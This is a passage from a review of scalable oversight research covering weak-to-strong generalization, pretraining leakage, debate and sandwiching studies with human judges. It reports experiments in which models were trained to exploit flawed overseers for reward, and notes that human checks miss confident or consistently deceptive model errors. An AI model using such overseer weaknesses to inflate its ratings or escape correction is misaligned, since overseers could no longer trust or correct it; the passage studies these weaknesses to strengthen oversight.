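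In the basic procedure, the overseer estimates the score directly. In the critiques procedure, the model lists the good words it is aiming for, and a second model tries to point out a bad word that the program would guess first. The overseer only has to decide whether any of these objections is right.

To make the test harder, the researchers also trained some models to exploit the overseer's flaws. They changed the reward to

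R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

where R_o is the flawed overseer's reward, R_r is the reward that an overseer without flaws would give, and α sets the strength of the incentive. The extra term is zero whenever the two overseers agree, so the model gains from it only by being overrated. The table shows the true scores, with α = 0.75 where the model had this incentive.

| Overseer | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, with incentive to exploit | Critiques | Critiques, with incentive to exploit |
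|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Under direct scoring, the negligent and biased overseers look almost the same. Both scored the clues above 4 points when the true scores were below 3. With critiques, the negligent overseer trained the model as well as a flawless overseer could, because it no longer had to find the dangerous bad words itself. The biased overseer still misjudged the objections that the second model raised. Testing critiques only on negligent overseers would therefore make the technique look much more effective than testing it only on biased ones.

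*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* acknowledges that the code determines which flaws each procedure covers. We can therefore learn little about people from the numbers. But the experiment shows why matching a human supervisor's accuracy is not enough. A small model used as the overseer has an unknown mixture of negligence and bias, and the results may depend on that mixture. The researchers expect AI assistance to help people notice things they would have missed, but not to correct a bias in their final judgment, so they consider it important to study that bias.

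### Errors that the model can bring about

People also make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and many of those mistakes are close to random. Flattery and manipulation, by contrast, push their judgments in a particular direction. Student models can filter out random errors much more easily than systematic ones, so even mild flattery of a supervisor could harm training more than severe fatigue.

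The student in a standard weak-to-strong experiment cannot flatter its small-model supervisor, because the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples before the student's training begins. A more humanlike small model would not make flattery possible unless researchers also let it judge the student's outputs during training, as the overseers in the CodeNames experiment do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimizing their work for human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they are least likely to notice.

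*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, tries to make debate robust to human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers on up to a share ε of questions of his choice. If the debaters are capable enough, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions the humans got wrong.

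Much depends on which questions μ covers. Suppose people always get one unusual kind of question wrong and all others right, and that kind makes up 1% of the questions they normally meet. If trained debaters steer every debate toward that kind, people will be wrong on every question that decides a debate, even though their error rate on the questions they normally meet is still 1%. The proposal acknowledges this problem. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

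One commenter asked how anyone could verify ε for questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could give better answers, which would help to estimate ε if μ were known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little. That would give them the most protection possible while keeping debate useful, but it would not tell them whether that was enough. The commenter also worried that Bob could overrule the answers to every question relevant to a particular claim, since those might be a tiny share of all possible questions, and Alice could then lose even when she was right.

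Measurements of real people would help with both the theory and the simulations. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes building known human biases into the adversarial training of debaters and analyzing judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures separately how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing they are to accept an answer. Two judges with the same accuracy can differ on both measures, and a simulated judge would need to match a person on both. Researchers could then give artificial overseers flaws measured in people, instead of flaws they had chosen themselves or happened to get with a small model.

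## Does pretraining make hidden knowledge look too easy to draw out?

Burns and colleagues described a disanalogy they called pretraining leakage. It could make experiments with small models as supervisors too optimistic, even if those models made exactly the mistakes that people make. The student models in the 2023 experiments had been trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people often perform the tested tasks well. The weak labels may only have had to draw out something the students had already seen many times.

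Their example was SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. In their version, the model is given a question with a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct. Suppose the question is which gas plants take in during photosynthesis, and the proposed answer is carbon dioxide. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included quizzes and forum posts in which people answered much the same question correctly. A supervisor that gets many science questions wrong can still show the student what the task is, and the student can answer from what it learned in pretraining.

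Suppose a superhuman model has learned by trial and error to recognize hidden security flaws in very large programs. It may never have seen anyone judge such programs correctly. Its knowledge would affect how it writes code, but nothing in its training would have connected that knowledge to saying whether a program is secure. Burns and colleagues expected such knowledge to be harder to draw out with weak labels, but this was an intuition that their main experiments could not test.

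### Leaked answers and leaked skills

Pretraining data can contain a test question word for word, a close equivalent of it, or only examples of people using the same skill. These kinds of leakage have different effects.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that included 0 to 3,162 exact copies of a test set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the number of problems solved, but scores rose steeply at around 100 copies. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

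Training on close equivalents of test questions can have a broader effect. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes finetuning models on near-equivalents of some benchmark questions and testing them on other questions from the same benchmark. The table shows accuracy on those held-out questions after the longer training run.

| Finetuning data | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
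|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| Clean data | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| Near-equivalents of other test questions | 62.4% | 68.9% |
| Exact copies of other test questions | 51.2% | 65.6% |

The advantage of near-equivalents over clean data was statistically significant for both models, but their advantage over exact copies was not. Training on some of a benchmark's questions in another form can therefore improve performance on the rest. This result is closer to the worry about SciQ, but the leak occurred in finetuning, and a leak in pretraining could have a larger or smaller effect.

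Leakage can raise or lower the PGR. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. If leaked material adds 10 points to both the student and the ceiling, the PGR rises to 20/30, or 0.67. But if only correct labels draw out the leaked material, the ceiling rises to 90% while the student stays at 70%, and the PGR falls to 0.33. The experiments are too optimistic only if weak labels also draw out the leaked material well.

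The problem is probably getting worse for anyone who repeats the 2023 experiments with old benchmarks and new models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of base models, which weak-to-strong experiments usually start from. It also describes traces of hidden tests in finished models. When researchers got Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a music task, the list included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden test.

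### Does leakage help prompting more than finetuning?

Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of finetuning. They had compared the two methods on seven of the language tasks. Prompting with five correctly labeled examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. Accuracy fell when the weak supervisor labeled the examples, so the labels in the prompt mattered. Even with these weak labels, prompting the largest students worked as well as plain finetuning or better, though finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

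The conjecture rests on how a base model responds to a prompt. Five science questions with marked answers look like part of a quiz, and the model predicts how such a text would continue. The most likely continuation is what a person would write, which is a correct answer if people usually answer these questions correctly in writing, but may be a mistake if nobody can answer them. Finetuning changes the model itself and rewards it for the right output, wherever the necessary knowledge came from. It should therefore depend less on whether similar text exists, although finetuning on weak labels also rewards some wrong outputs.

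Burns and colleagues left the test to future work. Schaeffer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They finetuned their contaminated models on a separate set of mathematics problems with correct solutions. Finetuning improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and worsened them in models that had seen more than 10. Yet on altered problems that the models had never seen, finetuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were getting better at mathematics in general while forgetting the solutions they had memorized.

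This fits the conjecture, because finetuning removed part of an advantage that prompting would have preserved. But the models were tiny compared with GPT-4, the leaked material was exact copies, and all the labels were correct. The result might not extend to the looser leakage in SciQ, where forgetting a few texts would hardly matter.

A direct test would compare two models pretrained on the same data, except that researchers would remove all text showing people performing a certain task from one model's data. If the conjecture is right, the removal should lower accuracy more when the model is prompted with weakly labeled examples than when it is finetuned on them. Small models would make the test affordable, but prompting works well only in large ones.

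### Leakage in the chess and reward modeling tests

The other two tasks in the 2023 study also had leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, the same format as the puzzles. It included only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, so the student had seen a lot of good chess and little bad chess. The leak was less direct than in SciQ, because the games recorded the moves players chose, while solving a puzzle required finding the best move.

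The larger models could solve many puzzles without any finetuning, by continuing the list of moves. Some students finetuned on a much weaker supervisor's labels did worse than the same model without finetuning. PGR can hide this drop because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 45% before finetuning and 40% after, and the ceiling 70%. The PGR is 0.4, although the weak labels made the student worse. A study of elicitation should therefore also report how well the student did before finetuning.

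The chess results also show that leakage doesn't guarantee success, since the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. In a more controlled chess experiment, researchers could pretrain otherwise identical models on games by players below different rating limits and test whether weak labels can still draw out better moves than any player in the data usually makes.

In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues acknowledged that one of their own remedies leaked some information. In this extra step, which they called generative finetuning, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations. The text included even the responses that people ranked lowest, so it did not reveal the preference labels. But people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student could have been trained on good answers before it learned to judge them, much as it could have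 been trained on correct science answers in pretraining.

They suggested fixing this by collecting the responses only from weaker models. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the gain of 10 to 20 points came from making the task more prominent to the student, and how much from showing it better answers than its supervisor could have written. With a superhuman model, it would still be possible to make the task more prominent, but those better answers would be unavailable unless the model wrote them itself.

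### Vision models that learned without labels

Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to avoid leakage. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong students were vision models trained with DINO, a method that uses no category labels and, roughly, rewards a model for representing different views of the same picture similarly. These models could not follow written prompts.

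AlexNet labeled pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed, trained a linear probe on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 of the pictures, and tested it on another 10,000. To measure the ceiling, they trained the same kind of probe on correct labels.

| Student | Weak supervisor | Student trained on weak labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
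|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The PGRs follow from the accuracies. The first student gained 60.7 − 56.6 = 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, and the second gained 7.6 out of 18.3. The second student, the better vision model, gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of a much larger gap. Two students of different designs are not enough to establish a trend.

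The experiment shows that a student can outperform its supervisor on a task without having seen anybody perform it, but it does not measure how much leakage inflated the language results. The PGRs are similar to those of plain finetuning on the language tasks, but the models, tasks and training all differ, so the similarity could be a coincidence. To measure the effect of leakage, researchers would need a second student that differed from the first only in having seen labels or captions.

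The improvement may also occur because a linear probe on a fixed representation has limited ability to reproduce AlexNet's mistakes. The theory of misfit predicts that such a student will improve even if knowledge of the task was not especially easy to draw out. A future model that could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes might not improve in the same way.

Whether the experiment fully removed human supervision depends on what counts as supervision. Humans defined the categories, and DINO was pretrained on ImageNet's own pictures, without the labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabeled visual training contains human supervision in two places. One is the choice of pictures, because photographers and dataset builders have already decided what counts as an object worth showing. For example, an image search for tigers returns mostly centered animals in familiar poses, and a search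 for cups returns many with the handle on the right.

The other is the training objective. A method that treats two views of a picture as the same thing assumes that the picture has one main subject, which is usually true of ImageNet but not of a crowded street or a microscope slide. Lao shows that DINO-type models became more accurate on ImageNet when trained on more pictures of single objects, but less accurate when the additional pictures were more generic.

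This standard would not rule out unsupervised learning, even though all machine learning involves human choices, because Lao accepts that assumptions are unavoidable and asks only that researchers state them. Lao also notes that some useful structure, such as geometry or motion, comes from the world and not from human preferences.

The argument has mixed implications for scalable oversight. Future models will probably also learn from data that people selected, so concepts that matter to people, such as honesty, may remain prominent in them. The DINO experiment resembles the real problem in that respect. But people cannot select data to highlight a distinction they have never noticed. ImageNet was organized around the categories the students had to identify, but nobody could organize a dataset around software flaws that only a superhuman model can recognize.

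### Pretraining as a starting point

Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that pretraining also gives the student a good starting point, even when the pretraining data doesn't include the answers. If pretraining helped only through leakage, weak-to-strong generalization would hold little promise for superhuman tasks.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* represents a concept as a direction v* in a space with a very large number of dimensions, d. The correct answer for an example depends only on the example's position along v*. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction, and training gradually turns the student's direction in response to the supervisor's labels. The researchers assume that the data vary most along some direction v. In place of pretraining, the student finds that direction by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that needs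 no labels. The quality of the starting point depends largely on

ρ = |v · v*|

which is 1 if the most prominent pattern in the data is exactly the concept to be learned, and 0 if the two have nothing in common.

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost certainly close to a right angle from v*. The researchers consider concepts that leave no simple trend for training to follow, and a number of examples that grows only in proportion to d. Under these conditions the student makes practically no progress, even with correct labels. If ρ is high enough, the student starts in a region around v* where training pulls it toward the truth. The expected squared distance from the truth then has an upper limit of roughly

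q · D₀ + (1 − q) · D∞

Here D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, D∞ is a lower value that depends on random noise and the supervisor's systematic bias, and q shrinks as training continues. The student improves, but the supervisor's bias limits how much improvement the theory can guarantee.

The guarantee applies only very close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the examples the researchers calculated. In their simulations, students succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees. The theorem also guarantees only that the student will end up near the truth, so a supervisor that is already very near the truth could still be better than the student.

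The researchers then looked for the same pattern in language models. As students, they used 154 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and 317 of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labeled data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 or so of Pythia, failed to outperform their supervisors. Student accuracy rose with further pretraining and then leveled off. On the harmlessness data, how well a linear probe could read the concept from a Pythia checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance.

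Comparing checkpoints from different stages of pretraining confirms that pretraining matters but cannot show why. Later checkpoints have better representations, but they have also been trained on more examples of people judging what is helpful or harmful. An early checkpoint of a large model may also be less capable than a fully trained small one, in which case it isn't a strong student.

Pretraining is also unnecessary in some settings. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied networks that combine fixed random features, with more features in the stronger model. For one kind of target, and under a simplifying assumption about the data, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Halving the supervisor's error would then cut the student's error to a quarter, without any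 pretraining. Moniri and Hassani found that when the supervisor's regularization is already optimal, a student can outperform the supervisor only if its own features suit the task sufficiently better, for instance because of pretraining. The claim that pretraining is essential is therefore plausible for language models and difficult concepts, but it doesn't hold in general.

The most important quantity for the leakage question is ρ. The theory's starting point comes from unlabeled data, so the student never has to see correct answers, but the concept must be closely related to the most prominent pattern in that data. If a superhuman ability depends on a real but faint pattern, the theory does not guarantee that weak labels will draw it out.

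### When the student knows only roughly where to look

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student starts with less knowledge. In its model, a response earns a reward for each of several tasks, and each task depends on one direction. Pretraining has narrowed the options for each task to a subspace, a smaller set of directions that includes the right one, but has not identified that direction. A small supervisor that specializes in one task has nearly found that task's direction. The student generates examples mostly within the relevant subspace, the supervisor scores them, and the student learns from the scores.

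If the subspace has s dimensions, the student needs on the order of s^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the whole space. Awano and Suzuki ran a simulation with 128 relevant dimensions out of 1,024. After 10,000 steps, many of the student's units for the target task had reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect, while its units for another task kept their original direction. When the student instead trained on correct answers to examples from the whole space, it had still not finished learning the target task after 20 million steps, and many units for the other task had drifted toward the target task's direction.

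This is elicitation in a fairly literal sense. The student did not start with the right direction, but its earlier knowledge greatly narrowed the search. Burns and colleagues found something comparable in language models. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning on correct labels. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, accuracy was 78%, which closed 60% of the gap. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal representation. This also means a student may contain better information than its answers show.

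However, Awano and Suzuki's result is weaker than their title may suggest. In their theory, the student's remaining error on the target task cannot fall below the supervisor's. The student surpasses the supervisor in that it learns the task while keeping other abilities, which the specialized supervisor never had. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, students became more accurate than their supervisors on the same task. Awano and Suzuki's proofs also concern the directions the network learns, not the accuracy of its final answers, and they require a reward function that is symmetric around zero.

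The theory nevertheless gives one way to make sense of the claim that latent knowledge is harder to elicit. Suppose pretraining narrows a familiar human skill to 100 dimensions but an unfamiliar superhuman one only to 1,000. The superhuman skill would then require about 32 times as many examples. It would also require a more accurate supervisor, because the theorem allows a supervisor error of at most order 1/√s. People would therefore need to provide more and better labels for the tasks they understand least.

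### Skills learned by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is likely to produce abilities that no text demonstrates, so weak-to-strong experiments on such abilities would be especially informative. Some studies come close, but the student model is not the one with the unusual skill.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the setup to interactive tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions and earns rewards for reaching subgoals. The strong model trained on the weak model's recorded attempts, including failures, and consistently outperformed it. In ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science experiments, it even outperformed a ceiling model. The effect is therefore not confined to questions with two possible answers. But the strong models were ordinary language models, and pretraining on text about science and everyday objects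 may well have prepared them for these tasks.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that models became substantially better at reasoning after being finetuned on long written chains of reasoning from significantly weaker models. In this setup, the supervisor demonstrates a way of working that the student does not yet use reliably, whereas the worrying case is a student with a skill that its supervisor cannot demonstrate.

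To study that case, researchers could invent a game that nobody has written about and train a large model to play it well by reinforcement learning. A weaker player would then label positions as winning or losing. After training on those labels, the large model might judge positions using its own skill, or it might only learn what the weaker player believes. The rules would provide the ground truth, and researchers could run the same test on a familiar game to see how much human commentary in the pretraining data helps.

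### Theorems that no one had proved before

Mathematics now offers natural examples of tasks without leaked answers. One is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Pagel reported, Levent Alpöge obtained with Claude in November 2026. No earlier text could have contained that proof, and a computer can check the formal version to provide the ground truth. Experimenters can now use questions that people have not already answered but that can still be graded.

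The intermediate steps of a new proof would make better test questions than the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had long written that the hypothesis was probably true, so a model could give the right verdict by repeating them. Researchers could take some of the steps, write false variants of others, and use a proof checker to confirm which statements hold. A small model or a person would label the statements as true or false, and a strong model would train on those labels. A second copy of the strong model would train on the checker's verdicts to provide the ceiling.

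Comparing the results with those for older theorems of similar difficulty would give a more direct estimate of the effect of leaked answers. Leaked skills would remain, because the student would still have been trained on centuries of mathematics and many examples of people finding errors in proofs. Once a new proof is public, it can also enter the pretraining data of later models, so researchers would have to use students trained before its publication or keep some of the new proofs private.

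## What did sandwiching with human participants show?

The first sandwiching test had an encouraging result, but in two later studies, people helped by a model did no better than they would have by accepting its answers. A likely reason for the difference is that participants in the first test knew some things the model did not, an advantage that people lose as models improve.

### The 2022 experiment

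Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. Both tasks used four-choice questions. The first drew them from MMLU, whose questions come largely from practice exams at high-school, university and professional level. The second used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story that long normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes for each question, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant passages.

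The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained through RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and they could reset the conversation to ask the same question again without its earlier answer in view. They then chose an answer and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without any help. The team excluded one participant from each group, so the results come from four people per task.

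| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best method without people | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

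In the best method without people, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a reward model picked the most promising attempt. On MMLU, the team also showed the assistant five questions with correct answers.

Individual participants using the assistant beat this method by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. They closed nearly 40% of the gap between its scores and the experts' scores. The expert scores are rough, though. The MMLU score is a guess at what a committee of experts would achieve, and the QuALITY score comes from people who had no time limit.

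On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked whether each of the four choices was true or false, with a reset between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. This let them check the model's answers against a source outside the model, which they did not have on MMLU.

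### How much do the caveats matter?

Without help, the two excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Keeping them would have raised the average for people alone to about 63% and 57%, still below the best results for the assistant alone, so the exclusion did not create the main finding. But both scored higher alone than the other four did when they voted with the assistant's help, although on different questions. Finding a more knowledgeable person would have worked at least as well as the oversight technique. That option won't exist for a model that knows more than everyone, so in this respect the exclusion made the experiment more realistic.

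Showing participants the correct answer after each question seems to have taught them little. Five of the eight did better on the second half of the assisted questions than on the first, but the average gain was only 0.7 points. But this comparison wouldn't show anything they learned in the first few questions, such as how far to trust the assistant.

The confident mistakes are more serious. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 assisted votes had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of these were right. If the confidence had been accurate, about one of the 84 would have been wrong. Instead about 16 were, which is most of the group's 22 mistakes. On QuALITY, 89 votes had the highest confidence and 88% of them were right, so these votes included about 11 of the group's 14 mistakes. Developers who kept only the most confident answers as training labels would have removed few of the errors.

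The voting rule probably made this worse. The team multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each answer, which makes sense if people make mistakes independently. Under this rule, if four people each choose the same answer with 80% confidence, their combined confidence is more than 99%. But all four had consulted the same model, which could have misled them in the same way. Adding supervisors would help less than usual if they all relied on the same assistant.

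On MMLU, people voting without the assistant reached 66.0%, slightly above the 65.6% for the best method without people. The model was more capable than the individual participants but no more capable than the four of them together, so this half of the experiment barely met the sandwiching condition that the model be more capable than the participants. Voting with the assistant's help was 12 points better than voting without it, but with only 100 questions in each condition, chance could shift this difference by about 12 points in either direction.

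QuALITY provides stronger evidence. The model clearly outperformed the unassisted vote, and the assistant raised the vote's accuracy by 36 points, far more than chance could explain. But the participants were short of time rather than unable to understand the text. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal had suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time. Such people can judge a passage once the assistant has found it, but a supervisor who could not understand the passage would gain much less from a quotation.

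### Did participants check the model or fill its gaps?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations from 2022. On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. A replication by the original team showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. Participants were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation, even though they had recommended this as a way to cross-examine the assistant. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

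People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so long conversations did not necessarily cause the mistakes. But the pattern suggests that participants may have simply answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any real oversight. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives about 55 correct answers. The model is right on 60% of all questions, including 60% of those the participant can't answer. If the participant answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 40 + 36 = 76 right together, although the participant has caught none of the model's mistakes on the unfamiliar questions. These figures are invented but close to the real ones for MMLU.

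Suppose a better model gets 80 questions right, including all 40 that the participant knows. The same strategy then gives 80 correct answers, and the participant adds nothing. If the advantage measured on MMLU in 2022 came from this strategy, it would shrink as models learned more of what people know.

The explanation fits QuALITY less well, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Participants may have been better than the model at interpreting a passage but worse at finding it. This division of labor is also useful, but it lasts only while people remain better at part of the task.

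### Debate and critiques with human judges

Researchers designed debate and critiques to help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss, and some early results were encouraging. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed evaluators model-written critiques of summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a collection of correct and flawed solutions for oversight research, reports that these evaluators found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. But finding flaws in a summary of a familiar kind of text requires no special expertise.

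Most debate studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were more accurate with debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right. This is a serious warning about unaided supervision, though judges in the same study were more accurate with debate.

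However, these experiments made consultancy weaker than it would usually be. They assigned the adviser's answer at random, so a judge who always trusted the adviser would be right half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it considers best, as it would in ordinary use, so a judge who always trusts it will be right as often as the model is. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak language models as judges, found that debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Debate raised accuracy when the stronger model was wrong but lowered it when that model was right.

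In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight technique than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model. In two studies of their own, they tried to find a simple technique that would improve on open consultancy.

### Studies in which deferring to the model was as good or better

For a study of conversations, the team recruited 192 people online. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Participants gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They had no other sources. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. They told participants that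 the model was usually but not always right, and gave them strategies that had seemed to work in 2022.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Always accepting the model's direct answer would have given 75%, and the difference was statistically significant.

The published figures make it possible to work out where participants lost accuracy. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and r the share of its right answers that they reject. On two-choice questions,

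combined accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, one for each participant. Participants got 72 of these right, so c, the share of the model's errors they corrected, was 37.5%. Combined accuracy was 71%, which implies that r, the share of the model's right answers they rejected, was about 18%. Participants gained about 9 percentage points by correcting the model's errors and lost about 13 by rejecting its right answers.

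People improve on the model only if the errors they correct, (1 − a)c, outnumber the right answers they reject, ar. If they corrected the same share of errors, participants would have had to reject fewer than 12.5% of the right answers to beat a model that is 75% accurate, and fewer than about 0.4% to beat one that is 99% accurate. The limit falls because a more accurate model leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake.

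Supervisors who increase the total number of mistakes may still be worth having if accepting a dangerous program is far worse than rejecting a safe one. In that case, the number of the model's errors they catch matters more than their average accuracy, and participants in this study missed most of those errors.

The team also looked at how participants reached the 72 right answers. In 20 cases, the model's replies supported the right answer during the conversation, although its answer had been wrong when the researchers tested it earlier. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together an answer from the model's replies, or both. Looking for contradictions does check the model's answers, but it would fail against a model that could deceive consistently.

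Half the participants had first read an argument from the model for each of the two answers, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. An unplanned analysis found that these participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. This resembles what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges, except that the human participants did not become less accurate when the model was right.

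The overall result may have been disappointing because people had too little time and nothing outside the model to check it against. The team addressed both problems in its next study, hiring 106 freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the subject online without using AI. Half also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The model was again right 75% of the time.

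Participants with the list averaged 73% accuracy and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 participants, the list significantly lowered accuracy, from 74% to 72%. For the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned a bonus for correct answers, the list made no significant difference. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert, so a better list might have raised accuracy.

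More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and participants may have become more confident in the whole answer each time they confirmed one of them. Paying participants for correct answers did not prevent this. Real evaluators who expect a generally capable model to be right might have the same bias even without reading its answer first.

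A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any answers from the model. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The 106 people's scores may have varied less because most of them usually ended up agreeing with the model. Its answers may have helped weak participants and held back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them to the group at random.

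These results fit a broader pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually beat both the people and the AI alone when the people were better at the task, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Cases where the AI is better matter most for scalable oversight. However, most of the studies tested ordinary collaboration rather than techniques for supervising a stronger model.

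The studies by Recchia and colleagues are also a limited guide to oversight in general, because they used two-choice questions, models that are now old, and very simple techniques. They show that people do not become good supervisors merely by talking to a model or researching its claims. A full debate with trained debaters might do better, but it would need to beat open consultancy.

### Objections to Cotra's proposal

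One reader of Cotra's original post on sandwiching raised some of these difficulties, giving an 80% probability that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that works across subjects would require major conceptual progress. The reader expected the most impressive results to come from projects that avoided the hard part, and thought many people would overlook the requirement to keep experts and their data entirely out of training.

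Cotra agreed with the requirement and wished she had stressed it more. But she thought that trying to solve the problem could lead to conceptual progress, and that too few people had tried for anyone to know how hard it was. The 2022 experiment did not fully meet the requirement, because participants saw the correct answer after each question, which was a form of expert help.

The same reader argued that people have faced similar problems for centuries without solving them. A business owner who needs a contract knows what the business wants but not the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, so an owner who is also a legal expert usually gets a better contract. Another reader replied that AI might make it possible to do what is too expensive for business owners, such as thinking about a question for the equivalent of a year. In one proposal, iterated amplification,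 AI systems imitate a very large team of people who each work briefly on a small part of the question. The first reader saw no reason to expect such a team to think like one person with a lot of time. The second conceded that the two are not equivalent, but said the argument for safety requires only that the team be as capable as an expert.

The contract example is harder than the questions in the experiments, where the right answer did not depend on what the participant wanted. Participants only had to extract knowledge from the model. A supervisor in the owner's position would also have to give the model information it lacks about their preferences, and the human studies described here did not measure this.

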